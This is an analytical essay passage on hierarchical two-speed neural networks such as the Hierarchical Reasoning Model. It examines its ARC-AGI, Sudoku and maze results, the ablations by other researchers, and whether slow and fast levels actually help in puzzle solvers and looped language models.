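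Wang and colleagues wanted to stop the network from settling too early. If each step of an ordinary recurrent network covered 60% of the remaining distance to its resting point (an invented figure), only about 1% of the distance would be left after five steps, and further steps would do almost nothing. In the two-module network, each slow update moves the fast module's resting point, so the fast module can keep computing.

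The design also makes training cheaper. Yamashita and Tani traced each error back through all the earlier steps, which requires storing them. Wang and colleagues send the error back only through the last update of each module. They justify this with a result about networks that have reached a resting point, where the exact correction contains the factor

(1 − J)⁻¹ = 1 + J + J² + …

and J measures how strongly a change in the state carries over to the next step. (In the full network J is a matrix.) They keep only the 1. If J is 0.1, the factor is 1.11 and little is lost, but if J is 0.5, the factor is 2 and the correction is half as large as it should be. The argument also assumes that the network has settled, which is doubtful when the fast module takes two steps between slow updates.

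The network can take several passes at a problem. After each pass, the training procedure compares the answer with the correct one, adjusts the connections, and starts another pass from the state the last one reached. An extra output learns to estimate whether the answer is already right, so that the network can stop. These repeated passes are independent of the two speeds and turned out to matter more than they did.

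### A model of answers

Training minimises −ln p(a | y), the surprise of the correct answer a given the puzzle y. The network never assigns a probability to the puzzle, so it is not a generative model of its input and cannot generate new puzzles. Its levels don't exchange predictions and errors either. As in the capture-the-flag agent, the slow module receives the fast module's whole state, but here the slow state is an input to the fast module and not a prior. The experiments on this network therefore bear on the design claim and not on the generative claim.

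The network became famous for its results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. Wang and colleagues report that the network scored 40.3% on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, after training on about 1,000 tasks. In their comparison, the language models o3-mini (OpenAI) and Claude 3.7 (Anthropic) scored 34.5% and 21.2%.

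They also describe the network as nearly perfect on hard Sudoku puzzles and mazes. For Sudoku, this applies to a version trained on 3.8 million puzzles. Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, list accuracies of 55.0% on Sudoku and 74.5% on mazes after training on 1,000 examples. These results are still striking because an ordinary transformer of the same size failed almost completely on both.

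On ARC-AGI-1, the two-module network scored more than twice as high as the ordinary transformer. But Wang and colleagues changed two things at once, because the transformer lacked the procedure that decides how many passes to run as well as the slow and fast modules.

### A comparison with the mouse cortex

Wang and colleagues looked for a resemblance to the brain in how many dimensions each module's activity uses. They measured this with the participation ratio,

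PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance of the activity along its i-th main direction. If activity varies equally along three directions, PR is 3. If the variances are 8, 1 and 1, it is 100/66, or about 1.5, because nearly all the variation lies along one line.

While the trained network solved 100 Sudoku puzzles, activity in the slow module had a participation ratio (PR), a measure of dimensionality, of 89.95, compared with 30.22 in the fast module. Before training, the two were about equal, at 40.75 and 42.09, so the difference came from learning. Researchers had found that activity in the mouse cortex also has more dimensions in higher areas than in lower ones. The ratio of high to low was about 2.25 in the mouse and 2.98 in the network, which Wang and colleagues call a close match.

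The match in numbers means little, because the slow module's PR rose as the number of puzzles increased from 10 to 100, while the fast module's stayed about the same. The ratio therefore depends on the number of puzzles used. The slow module's PR rose because the network reads its answer from the slow state, which therefore has to differ from puzzle to puzzle. If that state settled on one distinct pattern per puzzle, 100 puzzles could give a PR of up to 99, and the slow module's 89.95 is not far below that.

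The comparison also doesn't show that the modules differ in dimensionality because they run at different speeds. A network trained with both modules running at the same rate might develop the same difference, because the output would still come from only one of them. Wang and colleagues did not test this, and they call their evidence correlational. They suggest limiting the slow module's dimensions to see whether performance falls, but warn that this would disturb training in other ways.

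### What drives the ARC score

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then tested the network on puzzles that are not available online. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025) reports scores of 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The drop from about 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks to 32% was at the high end of normal. ARC Prize considered 32% impressive for such a small model and took it as a sign that the network had not simply overfitted the public tasks.

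Another ablation replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else, including the repeated passes. The transformer scored within about five points of the two-module network. The two were equal with a single pass, and with more passes the two-module network led by a margin that shrank as the number of passes grew. The two-module network does more computation for the same number of parameters, so the remaining gap may not come from its structure.

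The repeated passes had a much larger effect:

- Going from one pass to two added 13 points.
- Going from one pass to eight doubled the score.
- A network trained with up to 16 passes but allowed only one at test time scored over 15 points more than a network trained with one.

The last result means that refinement mostly helps the network learn and only secondarily helps it answer. It also explains much of why Wang and colleagues saw double the performance of their transformer, which had been trained without the adaptive passes.

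ARC Prize found that raising or lowering the number of slow or fast steps from 2 worsened the score, so the schedule matters somewhat. But cutting the fast steps to one per slow update both equalises the speeds and reduces the computation, so the result can't show which change was responsible.

The network also solves these puzzles in a narrower way than "reasoning" suggests. At test time it receives only the new grid and an identifier for the task, without the example grids, so it must already have learned the task's rule from those examples during training. It therefore can't attempt a task whose identifier it has never seen. When the researchers trained it only on the examples of the 400 tasks it would face, it still reached 31%.

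In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed the slow module, doubled the fast module from four layers to eight to keep the size the same, and updated it at every step. This version did as well as the original or slightly better, and training took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. Ge and colleagues also point out that the training method closely resembles that of diffusion models, which learn to turn a noisy image into a clean one from any stage. Both kinds of network learn to go directly from an intermediate state to the final answer. This may explain the network's performance better than its resemblance to the cortex does.

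### One small network for both levels

The Tiny Recursive Model alternates between slow and fast updates, like the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, but uses the same two-layer network for both. According to Es'kin and Smorkalov, a version with 5 million parameters solved 87.4% of the Sudoku puzzles, compared with 55.0% for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, and one with 7 million solved 85.3% of the mazes, compared with 74.5%. These tasks therefore don't require two separate modules. The Tiny Recursive Model also differed in other ways, including how far back training traced errors and how the connection weights were averaged over time, so the gain has several possible causes.

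The two states still have different jobs, one as a draft of the answer and the other as working memory. The network revises the working memory six times, then the draft once. Revising a draft less often than the work behind it makes sense without anything like the cortex's gradient of timescales.

Es'kin and Smorkalov varied this schedule in an early version of their own model, which also uses one network for both states. The table adds the number of times the network runs in one pass, counting both kinds of update:

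| Slow updates | Fast steps per slow update | Network runs per pass | Sudoku accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 63.8% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 64.6% |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 68.9% |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 70.5% |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 68.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 75.3% |
| 2 | 6 | 14 | 76.4% |

With two slow updates, accuracy rises from 64.6% at equal speeds to 76.4% when the fast state runs six times as often as the slow one. This does not show that separating the speeds helps, because accuracy rises with the total number of fast and slow runs, almost regardless of how they are divided, and the equal-speed setting is about as accurate as expected from four runs. A fair test would compare settings with the same total, such as five slow updates with one fast step each and two slow updates with four fast steps each, which both use ten runs. The table has no such pair.

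### A matched test in a language model

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, ran a comparison that does hold computation constant. They trained language models with 730 million parameters on 336 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each model has eight opening layers, a core of 12 layers that it runs eight times, and eight closing layers. In one version, the core repeatedly revises a single state. In the other, it revises a fast state three times and then a slow state once, and goes through this cycle twice. The two versions also have the same number of parameters and the same training data.

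The scores differed by more than one point on six of the ten benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Content | One state | Slow and fast states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Science questions | 37.60 | 39.83 | +2.23 |
| DROP | Questions about a passage | 40.38 | 42.18 | +1.80 |
| HumanEval+ | Programming | 34.15 | 35.37 | +1.22 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 59.51 | 57.32 | −2.19 |
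| MBPP+ | Programming | 47.35 | 44.71 | −2.64 |
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 29.20 | 22.00 | −7.20 |

ARC-Challenge is unrelated to ARC-AGI. Some of these gaps are tiny: HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so a gain of 1.22 points is two problems. The loss on MATH500 is harder to dismiss, because it is 36 problems out of 500 on the kind of multi-step task where a slow level that holds a plan should help most. Huang and colleagues did not repeat the training from different random starting points, so the amount of chance variation in the scores is unknown. The fast state also began as random noise, and starting the single state from noise raised its ARC-Challenge score by 3.34 points, so the two-speed model's gain on that benchmark may not come from the two speeds at all.

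For comparison, moving the repeated layers to the middle of the network, instead of repeating the whole stack, raised MATH500 by 12 points.

An important limit of the test is that the same 12 layers updated both the slow and the fast state, whereas the original network had a separate module for each. The success of the Tiny Recursive Model suggests that sharing layers does no harm on puzzles, but this may not hold for language. Huang and colleagues are still testing a version with separate modules.

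### Evidence for the slow module

*Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (Han, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion with language models that have about 1.2 billion parameters and separate slow and fast modules. After training, Han froze the slow state at its starting value and tested the models again. The loss, which is the average surprise of the next token in nats, rose by 0.91 in a model with 4 fast steps, by 1.56 with 8, and by 4.00 with 12 (from 4.31 to 8.31).

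These large effects show that the trained models rely on their slow modules, but not that the slow modules were necessary. Training adjusts each module to the other's output, so removing either one afterwards does damage, even if a model trained without it would have done equally well. Ge and colleagues ran a more informative experiment by training their version without a slow module from the start, although they used puzzles, not text.

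Han also trained a model that repeats a single block 12 times, with nearly the same number of parameters. It stalled at a loss of about 7.6, while the two-speed model reached 4.18. He considers this his strongest result, and five runs with different sizes and settings all stalled at about the same level. But the repeating model may not have trained properly. A smaller version, with 474 million parameters, reached 6.40, and models do not usually get worse as they grow. An ordinary 12-layer transformer also stalled, at 7.585, in a run Han counts as a failure, then reached 5.40 in the same number of steps after he changed the training settings. The single-state models of Huang and colleagues repeated their layers without a slow state and learned well.

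The most relevant of his experiments varied how often the slow module updates:

| Fast steps per slow update | Total fast steps | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.081 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.203 |
| 3 | 12 | 4.202 |
| 6 | 24 | 4.132 |

The model with the best result used the fewest steps, and its slow module updated at every step, so that module wasn't slow. Part of the model's advantage may come from training, which traced errors back through the last two fast steps in every model. Those two steps were half of the steps in this model but only a sixth in the one with 12. Even so, the table doesn't support the idea that the slow module helps by being slow. A second module may help for other reasons, such as giving the network a different operation to perform.

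Han found that the two-speed model was worse than an ordinary four-layer transformer by 0.20 when he trained both with fixed settings, but better by 0.23 when he gave each the best of eight settings. The first result held for three random starting points, while the second comes from one.

### Slow levels that follow the text

In all of these networks, the slow level is slow only in that it updates less often. When the network reads a sentence, each update of the slow state can still draw on all the words so far. A level can instead have a state that changes little from one word to the next, which is closer to the 2008 proposal, in which slow levels track causes that change slowly.

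Nyoma (2026), in *Harmonic*, built a small language model of this kind. It has three recurrent levels with time constants of about 4, 32 and 128 tokens, and the network can adjust how fast each level forgets depending on the input. Each level passes up the difference between its state and what the level above predicted. When he gave all three levels the same range of time constants, the loss rose from 8.178 to 8.679. When he kept the original time constants but passed up the raw states instead of the differences, the loss changed by at most 0.022.

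This is one of the clearer results in favour of the design claim. The equalised model differs from the full model only in its speeds. In another experiment, on a different text collection, the loss varied by about 0.16 between random starting points, so a gap of 0.501 is unlikely to be chance. The result still has the weakness of the ablation by Yamashita and Tani, because equal time constants may have left the model without a long memory. The equalised model also had a higher loss than Mamba (8.290), an established recurrent design without such a hierarchy. The full model's loss was only 0.112 lower than Mamba's, which could be chance.

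The result on prediction errors is limited because Nyoma did not train each level to predict the one below. All the connections learned only from the model's success at predicting the next token, so the "predictions" between levels could take any form that helped. Removing the prediction errors shows that this wiring adds nothing in this model, but does not show whether levels that learned to predict one another would do better.

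Gao (2026), in *Attention is just another name for coupling?*, describes an earlier version of his model whose slow pathway did not stay slow. The pathway's rate of forgetting was learned, and its memory shrank to about two tokens during training. In the models of Jiang and Rao and of Brucklacher and colleagues, by contrast, the higher levels became slow without being designed to. A likely reason for the difference is that Gao's model also has a fast pathway that can look back at every earlier token directly, so anything the slow pathway could remember was already available to the fast one.

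He then forced the slow pathway to be slow by feeding it averages over blocks of tokens. The model learned how much the fast pathway should use this input, starting from zero, and the amount stayed near zero. Switching the slow pathway off made no measurable difference. But he trained on only 500,000 tokens, several hundred thousand times fewer than Huang and colleagues, and a slow pathway might need much more text to become useful.

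### Where ARC scores and language models stand

General-purpose language models have since scored far higher on ARC-AGI than these small networks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved about 90% of ARC-AGI-1 in December 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solved about 85% of ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026. These models are vastly larger and reason by writing out long chains of intermediate steps, a method Wang and colleagues had called a crutch. The two-module network is still notable for performing so well with 27 million parameters, but its score is no longer evidence that slow and fast levels give an advantage over the standard approach.

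Large language models usually have no slow level. Each token passes once through a stack of layers, and every layer runs at the same rate. Some newer models repeat their layers, and Huang and colleagues sort most of these into two families, named after the models Ouro and Huginn. Both families revise a single state. HRM-Text, a language model that follows the design of Wang and colleagues, is a documented exception. It has separate slow and fast modules and makes three fast updates for each slow one. The companies behind the strongest closed models publish little about their architecture, so outsiders can't rule out that some of those models use slow levels.
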